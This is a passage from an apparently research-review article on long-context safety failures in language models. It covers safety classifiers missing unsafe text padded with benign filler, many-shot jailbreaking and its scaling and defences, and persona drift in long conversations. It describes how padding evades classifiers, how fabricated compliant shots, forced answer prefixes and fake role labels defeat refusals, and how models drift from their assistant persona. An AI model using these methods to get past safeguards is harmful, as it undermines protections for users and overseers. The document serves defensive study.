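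Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the position numbers for every document, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain the collapse. When they let only the 256 best-scoring documents take part in the later layers, success at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model. This is good evidence that competition for attention caused most of the loss. However, many of the added documents were chosen to resemble a correct answer, so this test is harder than one with neutral padding.

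### Fifteen classifiers, one unsafe passage

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested safety classifiers on padded inputs. Prompts in classifier benchmarks are short, with benchmark averages of 8 to 182 words across the 17 they used. They took safe and unsafe passages from these benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia text until the input reached a target length, from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, they discarded any chunk of Wikipedia that one of several classifiers flagged on its own. This condition, called Benign-Fill, has 30,400 inputs.

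The study covered 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 classifiers. Their unsafe recall, the percentage of unsafe inputs they labeled unsafe, fell by an average of 50.12 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words | Unparseable outputs at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
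| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 39.71% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% | 0.00% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.41% | 17.09% | 25.09% | 7.45% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 0.00% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 6.50% |

The average decline is monotonic, as Chen and colleagues say, but NemotronGuardV2's is not. Recall on safe inputs fell by an average of only 1.30 points. Most of the classifiers answered "safe" more often as inputs grew longer, and at the longest length ShieldGemma gave that answer to every input.

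WildGuard's score of 0.09% overstates how often it mistook unsafe text for safe. At the longest length, 39.71% of its outputs were not in the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors whatever the correct label was. An English word is often more than one token, so the longest inputs probably exceeded the 32,000-token window of the Mistral model that WildGuard builds on. Neither point explains the drop to 2.27% at 16,384 words very well, and they explain the 13.73% at 4,096 words even less.

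The results hold for other kinds of filler. With chat conversations, code or Chinese Wikipedia in place of English Wikipedia, the average recall of six classifiers fell by 33 to 41 points.

Neutral filler did little harm in Liu's experiment but much more here, probably because Liu's question repeats the wording of the statement to be found, which gives the relevant tokens a large advantage in score. A classifier has to detect harmful content whose wording isn't given in advance, so the gap $g$ is probably smaller and less filler is needed to overcome it.

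### Share or length?

Padding both lengthens the input and reduces the unsafe passage's share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues added a second condition, Needle-Repeat, in which copies of the unsafe passage fill the whole input. The input is then 100% unsafe text at every length, so the equation above predicts no loss from dilution.

Averaged over the 13 models, using the strict setting where there are two, unsafe recall fell from 76.04% to 25.10% in Benign-Fill and from 85.41% to 67.50% in Needle-Repeat. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the decline in Benign-Fill and that length itself accounts for the remaining 18 points or so, perhaps because of window limits or positions that the models rarely met in training. This split is rough, because repetition gives a classifier many chances to catch the same passage and so may mask some of the effect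 of length.

Other experiments conflict on whether length does harm without dilution. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on those multiple-choice problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy dropped even when they masked the filler, which kept it from competing for attention and left only the distance between the facts and the question.

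Liu disputes this use of masking because masked filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models don't encounter in training. In the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. On multiple-choice problems, though, 4,096 tokens of visible blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. Some padding therefore hurts reasoning even when it contains no information, which makes a moderate effect of absolute length on classifiers plausible.

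Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that context length weakens chat models' safety behaviour more than the harmfulness of the content does. This is hard to reconcile with the effect of harmful demonstrations in many-shot jailbreaking, which the next section covers.

### Inside the classifiers

Chen and colleagues measured how much attention goes from the last position, where the verdict forms, to the unsafe passage in six of the classifiers, averaged over all heads and layers. When the input grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. In the simple model with $g = 7$, an equally large increase, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts the weight 62-fold. The real classifiers' attention to the passage therefore falls much less than the simple model predicts.

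Specialised attention heads are part of the reason. The 5% of heads that attend most to the unsafe passage account for 28.3% to 52.4% of the total attention on it, depending on the classifier. Mostly the same heads attend strongly to the passage in the general-purpose models from which developers made the classifiers, and fine-tuning for safety strengthened this tendency.

The classifier's verdict depends on the margin, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". If the margin is positive, the classifier answers "unsafe". In Benign-Fill, the margins on unsafe inputs shifted downwards in all six classifiers, and in several of them many margins fell below zero. In Needle-Repeat, the margins did not shift consistently, and attention on the unsafe text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

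Attention, margin and recall are also correlated with one another after controlling for length, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83. But the 48 data points come from only six models, so differences between the models could produce part of the pattern. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the correlations prove causation.

The six classifiers caught 47.8% of unsafe inputs that were 8,192 words or longer. When Chen and colleagues hid the filler and left only the unsafe passage and the template visible, recall rose to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible in place of the passage, recall was 24.0%, so shortening the input does not help by itself.

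They also multiplied the specialised heads' attention to the unsafe passage. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. This confirms that the specialised heads contribute to the verdict. But hiding the filler raised recall by 22.5 points, so attention from the last position in these heads explains only part of the failure. Filler can also affect the activations at earlier positions, which the increase in attention does not change.

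### Undoing the dilution

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining. One splits the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classifies each separately and flags the whole input if any chunk is unsafe. The unsafe passage then again makes up a large share of its chunk. The other divides the scores in the specialised heads by a number $\tau$ below 1, which widens every gap from $g$ to $g/\tau$. In the simple model, $\tau = 0.5$ turns a gap of 7 into 14 and raises the token's weight at 100,000 tokens from 0.011 to 0.92.

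For the padded inputs, Chen and colleagues report F1, which combines recall and precision (the percentage of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct). Chunks raised the average F1 across six classifiers and all lengths from 64.86 to 82.03, and sharpened heads raised it to 76.41. At the longest length, chunks raised F1 from 40.2 to 79.4, almost as high as the 82.7 that the unmodified classifiers reach at 256 words.

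On a separate set of 960 inputs, each with a harmful request inside long harmless text, splitting the input into chunks raised the classifier's recall from 65.00% to 81.25%, and sharpening heads raised it to 75.17%. Recall reached 100% with chunks on a set of many-shot attacks, but those inputs have harmful demonstrations throughout, so nearly every chunk contains something for the classifier to flag.

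Chunking causes more false alarms, because each additional chunk is another chance for one. On the padded inputs, the rate of safe texts flagged as unsafe rose from 16.92% to 29.40% with chunks and to 21.94% with sharpened heads. If 64-word chunks were used for every input, 75.45% of safe inputs at the longest length would be flagged. Chen and colleagues avoid the highest false alarm rates by choosing the method's settings based on input length.

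### Weak signals and broken outputs

For the six classifiers that Chen and colleagues examined internally, the evidence suggests that length is more likely to weaken a familiar signal than to produce a new state. The margin falls gradually as inputs get longer, and low margins are not unusual. Even at 256 words, the average classifier misses about a quarter of the unsafe inputs. Hiding the filler restores most of the lost recall, which suggests that the classifier can still recognise the unsafe passage and that the filler is obscuring it.

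A short-prompt control is still missing, one that compares the activations for a long padded input with those for a short, mildly harmful text that gives the same margin. The activations might differ a great deal, since a margin is only one number. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, padding replaced the relevant material with something else of similar size, so the whole vector need not resemble that of a short borderline text. This hardly matters for a classifier that outputs one label. But a chat model goes on to write an answer, and the parts of the vector that don't affect the margin could affect what it writes. The model's own growing text could also affect the answer when the refusal signal fades during long reasoning.

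WildGuard's unparseable outputs are a better candidate for a region of internal states that short inputs do not normally reach. A weaker sign of harm would explain why a classifier answers "safe" more often, but not why it fails to answer in the required format, as happened with two out of five of the longest inputs. If the cause is inputs exceeding the model's context window, the state is new but not very interesting, and software that rejects oversized inputs would prevent it.

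## Many-shot jailbreaking

A many-shot jailbreak fills the context with invented exchanges, called shots, for the model to imitate. In each one, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant complies. The attacker's real request comes after dozens or hundreds of these shots. With enough of them, models comply with requests that their safety training taught them to refuse. The attacker writes the whole context, including the answers attributed to the assistant, so all of it is off-policy text.

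### From five shots to 256

Researchers already knew that a handful of such examples could weaken a model's refusals. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hundreds. It used three kinds of test: harmful requests, such as those about weapons or disinformation; yes/no questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy; and harmless questions that a jailbroken model answers with an insult.

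Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Five shots had no effect on it, while 256 worked consistently. The success rate on harmful requests was still rising at prompt lengths of almost 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues also gave the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and around 128 shots were enough for every model. A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the attack on HarmBench and got consistent results.

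When the final request was about deception, examples that were all about discrimination failed to jailbreak the model, but the same number of examples from a wide mix of other topics worked about as well as examples about deception. Length alone cannot explain this difference, which counts against Kim and colleagues' conclusion that context length matters more than harmful content. The success of the mixed examples, none of which were about deception, also suggests that the examples change a general tendency to comply.

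### A power law

Success rates miss very unlikely answers, so Anil and colleagues also recorded the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular text. Lower values mean a likelier answer. Averaged over requests, it followed

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

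where $C$ sets the starting height, $\alpha$ sets how fast the value falls, and $K$ is a floor. With $K = 0$ this is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, so Anil and colleagues call $C$ the intercept and $\alpha$ the slope.

In an invented case with $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the formula gives a negative log-likelihood of $10/\sqrt{5} \approx 4.5$ for one request at five shots, which is a probability of about 1%. At 256 shots it gives $10/16 = 0.625$, or 54%. A tester who draws a few answers at each length would see no effect at five shots and a strong one at 256, although both results come from the same smooth curve. Measuring the negative log-likelihood in short contexts can therefore help to forecast the model's behavior in long ones.

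Anil and colleagues also replaced the harmful exchanges with examples from tests of trivia, logic and common sense, and the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers again followed power laws. They take this as evidence that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and so had steeper slopes. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning use the same mechanism, it will be hard to block the attack without harming the model's ability to learn ordinary tasks from context.

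More shots do not always make the attack more successful. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) reports that plain many-shot prompts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on 16% of AdvBench requests with 16 shots, 45.0% with 64 and 41.9% with 128.

Anil and colleagues also tracked the intercept and slope through safety training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised the intercept and left the slope largely unchanged. So did reinforcement learning, which trains it on scores for its own answers, and training aimed at the attack itself, which used many-shot prompts of up to ten shots. In the invented case, doubling $C$ from 10 to 20 raises the number of shots needed for a 37% chance of a harmful answer from 100 to 400, which an attacker can still reach with a long enough context. Anil and colleagues conclude that the usual training is good enough only against the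 short version of the attack, so a test that stops at five shots would give a misleading result.

### Shots as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of shots and steering with one formula. It treats the model as estimating the odds that a particular persona is answering. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of those odds is a starting value plus the evidence seen so far.

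If every shot counted equally, $N$ shots would contribute $\gamma N$, where $\gamma$ is the evidence from one shot. Real models learn more slowly than that as the context grows, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$, which leaves $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. (This $\alpha$ is a different quantity from the slope in the power law.) Adding $m$ times a steering vector changes the starting value by $am$. Together,

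$$L = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

where $L$ is the log odds, $b$ is the starting value without steering, and $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona. The function that turns $L$ into $p$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at $L = 0$. Setting $L = 0$ and solving for $N$ gives the crossover, the number of shots at which the persona becomes the likelier hypothesis:

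$$N^* = \left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the crossover is at $6^2 = 36$ shots. A steering term of $am = +2$ lowers it to $4^2 = 16$ shots.

| Shots | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, $am = +2$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88.1% |
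| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% |

The same amount of steering replaces more shots later in the context, because each additional shot adds less evidence than the one before. It replaces 20 shots at the first crossover (16 instead of 36) and 28 at the next level (36 instead of 64).

Under this formula, if safety training mainly lowers $b$, from −6 to −12 in this example, the crossover moves from 36 shots to 144 but does not disappear. To remove it, training would have to reduce the evidence the model takes from each shot.

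Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 shots. They used five sets of 1,000 questions about whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three sets represent psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two represent nihilist outlooks. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at $r = 0.98$, and the predicted crossover points with the real ones at $r = 0.97$. Predicting the crossover is harder because many points on an S-shaped curve lie near 0 or 1, where a rough fit is good enough. The persona's answer is "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only made one of the two words more likely could not have produced these results.

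The evidence covers a narrow range. The three models in the study have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the formula allows only two hypotheses. Each answer in the persona tests was a choice between two words, which is far simpler than writing a page of instructions. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions, and the pattern did not hold under very strong steering. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

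Within those limits, the formula gives an estimate of how much it matters that the attacker writes the shots. Suppose the model in the example received 36 harmful requests one after another and answered them itself, with each answer that fits the persona counting as a shot. The first answer would have a 0.2% chance of fitting, and the seventeenth, after sixteen that fit, would have an 11.9% chance. The probability that all 36 fit is about $10^{-36}$. The model could in principle reach the crossover through its own answers, but in practice it never would, whereas an attacker can paste in the whole context at once.

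### Comparing activations

Mishra and colleagues found that shots and steering produce different activations in Llama-3.2-1B, although similar ones might be expected if both feed into the same log odds. They placed between 1 and 64 shots before a harmful request and appended an answer that the model had written with its refusal direction removed. They then compared the activations at the request and the answer with those that steering produces for the same text without shots.

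The prompted and steered activations were closest with no shots and grew further apart as shots were added, even though the model stopped refusing at 32 to 64 shots. Mishra and colleagues' theorems imply that no prompt can match the steered activations exactly, but they don't predict this growing distance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods bypass refusal by different means, and they argue that Bigelow and colleagues' account does not describe what happens inside the model.

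Both results can be true, because Bigelow and colleagues predict a single number, the log odds of an answer, while the distance between two vectors depends on every coordinate. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the projection onto the refusal direction and one number for everything else. A refused request gives $(4, 0)$, and steering changes this to $(0, 0)$. If 64 shots give $(0, 6)$, they remove the refusal signal as completely as steering does, but the distance to the steered state grows from 4 to 6.

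Any long prefix will change the "everything else", because it adds new topics, a repeated format and later positions. Mishra and colleagues compared their shots only with no prefix, so 64 harmless exchanges might have moved the activations just as far. The growing distance is good evidence that the internal states differ, but only weak evidence about why the model complies.

Bigelow and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that shots do more than move activations further along one direction. They computed steering vectors from contexts with several shots and scaled them to the same length as the vectors from single questions. The multi-shot vectors had less effect on behaviour, whereas the two kinds of vector would have been identical after scaling if shots only moved activations along that direction. Part of what the multi-shot vectors captured therefore probably lies outside the direction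 that controls behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured where the activations move as shots are added. They ran short harmful and harmless prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the two directions in which the activations varied most. Plotted along these directions, the harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups. They then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 shots before harmful requests. With one shot, the activations at the last token lay mostly among those of harmful prompts. With each increase they moved further towards the harmless group, and at 16 shots they had crossed over completely.

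This is the closest thing to a short-prompt control in the work on many-shot attacks, because short prompts define the region where the many-shot activations end up. It suggests that a long context can make a harmful request look like an ordinary harmless one on this map. But the map shows only two of thousands of dimensions, and in the others the activations may be unlike those of any short prompt. Moving into the harmless region also doesn't seem to be enough to make the model comply, since Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of only 16% at 16 shots for the same Llama model, though with different prompts.

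Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain the movement as a kind of temporary fine-tuning on the harmful examples. They write the shift in the activation $Z$ for a request $x$ as

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on example $i$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The formula comes from treating the many-shot activation as that of a slightly fine-tuned model, so it cannot prove that the context works like fine-tuning. It also fits the data poorly. The sum divided by $N$ is an average, and adding more examples of the same kind leaves an average where it was. To get a shift that grows with the number of shots, $\eta$ would have to grow as well, and the formula gives no reason why it should.

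### What counts as success

When Mishra and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B for a program to hack into a secure network, the model no longer refused at 64 shots. It instead described a social media program to promote a secure network. This harmless, confused answer counts as a successful attack because their measure checks for refusal phrases. Some of the successes in their experiment may therefore come from a small model's confusion.

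*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested many-shot prompts with up to 256 shots on ordinary models and on pruned models, which had some of their weights removed. Neither a list of refusal phrases nor the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reliably distinguished the pruned models' answers from the ordinary models'. A many-shot prompt contains hundreds of harmful exchanges, and a pruned model can repeat parts of them without answering the new request. The classifier then correctly flags the repeated text as harmful, even though the attacker already had it in the prompt.

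With StrongREJECT, a more careful automatic measure of harmfulness, the ordinary models' answers still became more harmful as the number of shots rose, and pruning reduced the effect.

### Shorter routes to the same behaviour

Much shorter inputs can also stop a model from refusing. Mishra and colleagues forced the same Llama-3.2-1B that needed 32 to 64 shots to begin its answer with "Here", which raised the success rate from 16.1% to 96.0% by the same crude measure. Anil and colleagues added a short string, optimised by computer to weaken refusals, to their prompts. The string made harmful answers far more likely when the prompt contained no shots, but it made much less difference when there were many.

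Anil and colleagues suspect that this pattern arises because the string works only at the position for which it was optimised, and each additional shot moves it. The pattern would also be expected if the string and the shots pushed the model towards the same state, since the second push would then have less effect.

These comparisons show that long contexts are not necessary for the behaviour. Both experiments recorded only outputs, so they don't show whether long and short jailbreaks produce similar activations. To find out, someone would have to record the model's activations on the same request after 256 shots and after a short jailbreak, and check whether the same intervention restores refusal in both cases.

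### Defences

Defenders have tried changing the prompt, the model's weights, and how the application passes on a user's text. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) combines the last two. The failure rates in the table come from different tests and judges, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Source and defence | Test | Failures without defence | Failures with defence |
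|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues: refusal examples before the prompt | Deception, 205 shots | 61% | 54% |
| Anil and colleagues: warnings before and after the prompt | Deception, 205 shots | 61% | 2% |
| Ackerman and Panickssery: fine-tuning and removal of role markers | Insults, 48 shots | 96–97% | 1–2% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues: one refusal example after the request | HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |

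Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer. Unlike Anil and colleagues, they found that training flattened the slope. For insults, it went from −0.013 to about zero, so further shots no longer made an insult more likely. They attribute this to the variety of role labels in their training data, but the length of the training attacks may also explain it. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and, for supervised fine-tuning, tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested with up to 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest in training.

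The slope stayed negative on one set of harmful questions, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that their fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They used at most 8,192 tokens, which they give as the model's context limit, although Ma and colleagues put it at 128,000.

The other half of their defence concerns who can write as the assistant. The plain attack needs developer access, as Anil and colleagues note, but an ordinary user can type the dialogue into one message with made-up labels. In Claude 2.0, changing the labels did not weaken the attack and seemed to strengthen it. Anil and colleagues also found that, over many shots, the activations at made-up labels came to resemble those at the real ones. A long context can therefore partly undo the separation between roles that the chat format is supposed to provide.

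In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, removing the real markers prevented almost all failures on three sets of harmful questions, even without fine-tuning. It was much less effective against insults, where 54% to 73% of the answers were still inappropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model could not interpret the unfamiliar labels, in which case the protection would be weaker in more capable models.

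They also added vectors inside the network intended to label text as the user's or the model's own, including one from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. Every version either did nothing or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. These results don't support the idea that the attack works because the model mistakes the invented answers for its own, though authorship could still matter, since the vectors may have been the wrong ones.

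The defence by Chen, Zhang and colleagues adds a single fixed exchange, a harmful question and a refusal, after the user's request. It needs no training and barely changed the model's scores on ordinary tasks. Without the defence, 63.5% of attacks succeeded, though the paper's table gives this figure for 32 shots and its text for 64. The rate was 58.0% with the exchange at the start of the context and 42.5% with it in the middle. With the exchange at the end, the rate fell to 4.2% and stayed at or below that level with up to 256 shots. The difference between the two prompt defences of 2024 fits this pattern, because the successful one also placed text after the attack.

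The added exchange must act at positions after the harmful request, where the model prepares and writes its answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe it as pulling the request's activation back to where it was, but this cannot be literally true, because attention only reaches earlier positions and text placed after the request cannot change the activations there. The effects of hundreds of shots are still present in the context, but a few lines of text are enough to override them, so the model does not get stuck in whatever state the shots produce.

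### Newer models

Plain many-shot attacks were already much less effective against the commercial models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested. On HarmBench, the undefended success rate was 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crescendo, an attack that steers a conversation towards harmful content over several turns, succeeded far more often, at 46.0% and 57.0%. The gap could arise because the model writes the assistant's answers itself in a Crescendo conversation. But Crescendo also approaches its goal gradually, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

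OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of messages and actions, according to the model's system card. *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra responds more safely when the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request.

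These are the company's own measurements, and a single refusal rate is not enough to tell whether a model starts out less likely to give harmful answers (a higher intercept) or learns more slowly from added examples (a flatter slope). A model that fails at 2,000 shots instead of 200 would look much safer on most tests. Testers would need to measure the probability of a harmful answer at several context lengths, as Anil and colleagues did for Claude 2.0, to see whether the newer training has changed how a model learns from harmful examples.

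## Persona and value drift in long conversations

In an ordinary conversation, unlike in a many-shot attack, the model writes the assistant's side itself. As the conversation goes on, chatbots sometimes drop an instruction they followed at first, or stop behaving like an assistant at all. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for gradual movement away from the default assistant character. Measurements of activations suggest that the model's position mostly depends on what the user has just written, rather than moving a little further with every turn.

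### Forgetting the system prompt

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) is an early study of whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a test question and a short program to score the answer. They then had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with different system prompts talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with the test question and checked whether the answer still followed the prompt. Averaged over 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its system prompt markedly less within the eight rounds and began to follow the other copy's instructions instead.

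The researchers suspected that attention dilution caused the drift, and looked at one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The head's attention to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer. Simple dilution would not produce that plateau, because every new token should slightly lower the system prompt's share of attention, whether the user or the model wrote it.

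To explain the plateau, Li and colleagues analysed an idealised transformer without MLPs or normalisation. They describe its activations with a convex cone, a set of vectors that contains every positive combination of its members. For example, the compass directions between north and east form a convex cone. If the system prompt's vectors lie in a narrow cone, and each attention head maps the cone into itself, then every token the model generates stays in the cone. User tokens can come from outside the cone and widen it.

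In this theory, the model's own text keeps its internal states in a familiar region, and the user's text moves them out of it. But the assumption about the heads already implies much of this conclusion. The result that the cone widens also assumes that user vectors are random, and guaranteeing that the cone covers the whole space takes about four times as many vectors as there are dimensions. For the 70B model that is roughly 33,000 tokens, eight times Llama 2's context limit. The "user" in the experiments was also a copy of the same model, so its text was not very foreign.

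An intervention gives better evidence that attention matters. Li and colleagues raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, so that at $k = 0.5$ a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its system prompt more closely but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before user messages also helped, especially in later turns. The repeated prompt renewed a signal that the conversation had weakened, much as filler weakens the signal in a safety classifier.

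### 275 characters and one axis

A system prompt adds instructions to a persona the model already has from training. Lu and colleagues studied whether models drift from that default persona, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they created 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. A judge model labelled each answer as fully, partly or not in role.

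For each character, they then averaged the middle-layer activations over the answer tokens, separately for fully and partly in-role answers. Each average is a role vector, so a character could have up to two. They dropped categories with fewer than ten answers, which left between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or ghost, to evaluators and consultants, and the characters fell in nearly the same order along it. The average activation for each model's default answers lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading directions.

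Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means, much like the refusal direction:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation for default answers and the $\bar{h}_r$ are the $R$ role vectors from fully in-role answers. A high projection means that the model is answering much as it does by default. Every vector in the formula comes from a single question and its answer, so the axis measures long conversations on a scale that short prompts define.

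Steering a model along the axis changes its behaviour. When Qwen was told in a system prompt to be a debugger and then asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

One axis leaves most of the model's state undescribed. In answers from a set of real chats, even all the components of the persona space together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Two conversations with the same projection onto the axis can therefore have very different activations.

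### Up to fifteen turns

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues chose four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 shared the role of the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under study had no system prompt. They measured the projection onto the Assistant Axis, averaged over the tokens of each answer.

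In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within the range of the default persona. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they ended up much further from the Assistant end. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users. The coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit, so the number of turns cannot explain the difference.

In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen at first hedged about whether it was aware. The user kept objecting and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then the projection had fallen far, and Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real".

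The curve for each domain is an average over many conversations, so a smooth curve does not prove that individual conversations change smoothly. If half the conversations in a group jumped to a low value at turn 3 and the other half at turn 10, the average would still slope downwards.

### The latest message

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. They then used a regression to predict, from each message, the position of the model's next answer on the axis and the change in position since its previous answer. The share of the variation that the predictions accounted for ($R^2$) was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

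Two simple models make the difference clear. In the first, each message sets the position. In the second, each message pushes the model from wherever it was:

$$p_t = f(u_t) + \varepsilon_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_t = p_{t-1} + g(u_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the position after user message $u_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Lu and colleagues found that user messages predict the position well and the change in position less well. If each message shifted the model from its previous position, as the word "drift" implies, we would expect the reverse.

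The first model can even account for the 0.10. Let $V$ be the variance of $f(u_t)$, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $\rho$ the correlation between $f(u_t)$ and $f(u_{t-1})$. If the relationships are linear, the share of the change that the latest message predicts is

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{(1-\rho)^2\, V}{2(1-\rho)V + 2\sigma^2}$$

If the $R^2$ for the position is 0.65, in the middle of the measured range, and successive messages are unrelated, the formula gives an $R^2$ of 0.32 for the change. If the messages have a correlation of 0.55, which is plausible within the same conversation, it gives 0.10. So a model whose persona carried nothing over from one turn to the next could have produced both numbers.

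The earlier conversation can still matter because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the user's messages depend on what came before. A user who writes "I can feel it - there's something else happening here" is reacting to the model's earlier answers. The model's own text may therefore influence its later state through the user, but a regression on the latest message counts that influence as an effect of the message alone.

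The regression has two more weaknesses. The messages come from all four domains, so part of the $R^2$ may only reflect that embeddings of coding questions differ from those of messages written in distress. And the position is an average over the answer's tokens, so an emotional answer to an emotional message might score low partly because of its vocabulary. A more direct test would send the fifteenth message of a drifted conversation to the model as its first. If the projection were just as low, the earlier fourteen turns would have affected it only by leading the user to write that message.

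The messages at each end of the scale were consistent with the results by domain. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the default. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked what it feels like to be the model or demanded a particular literary voice were associated with low positions on the scale.

### Short prompts that move the persona

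Lu and colleagues designed another experiment to test whether a low position on the axis leads to harm, but it also works as a short-prompt control. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded where the model's first answer lay on the axis. They then tested each opening with 440 different harmful questions, asking one per conversation in the second turn.

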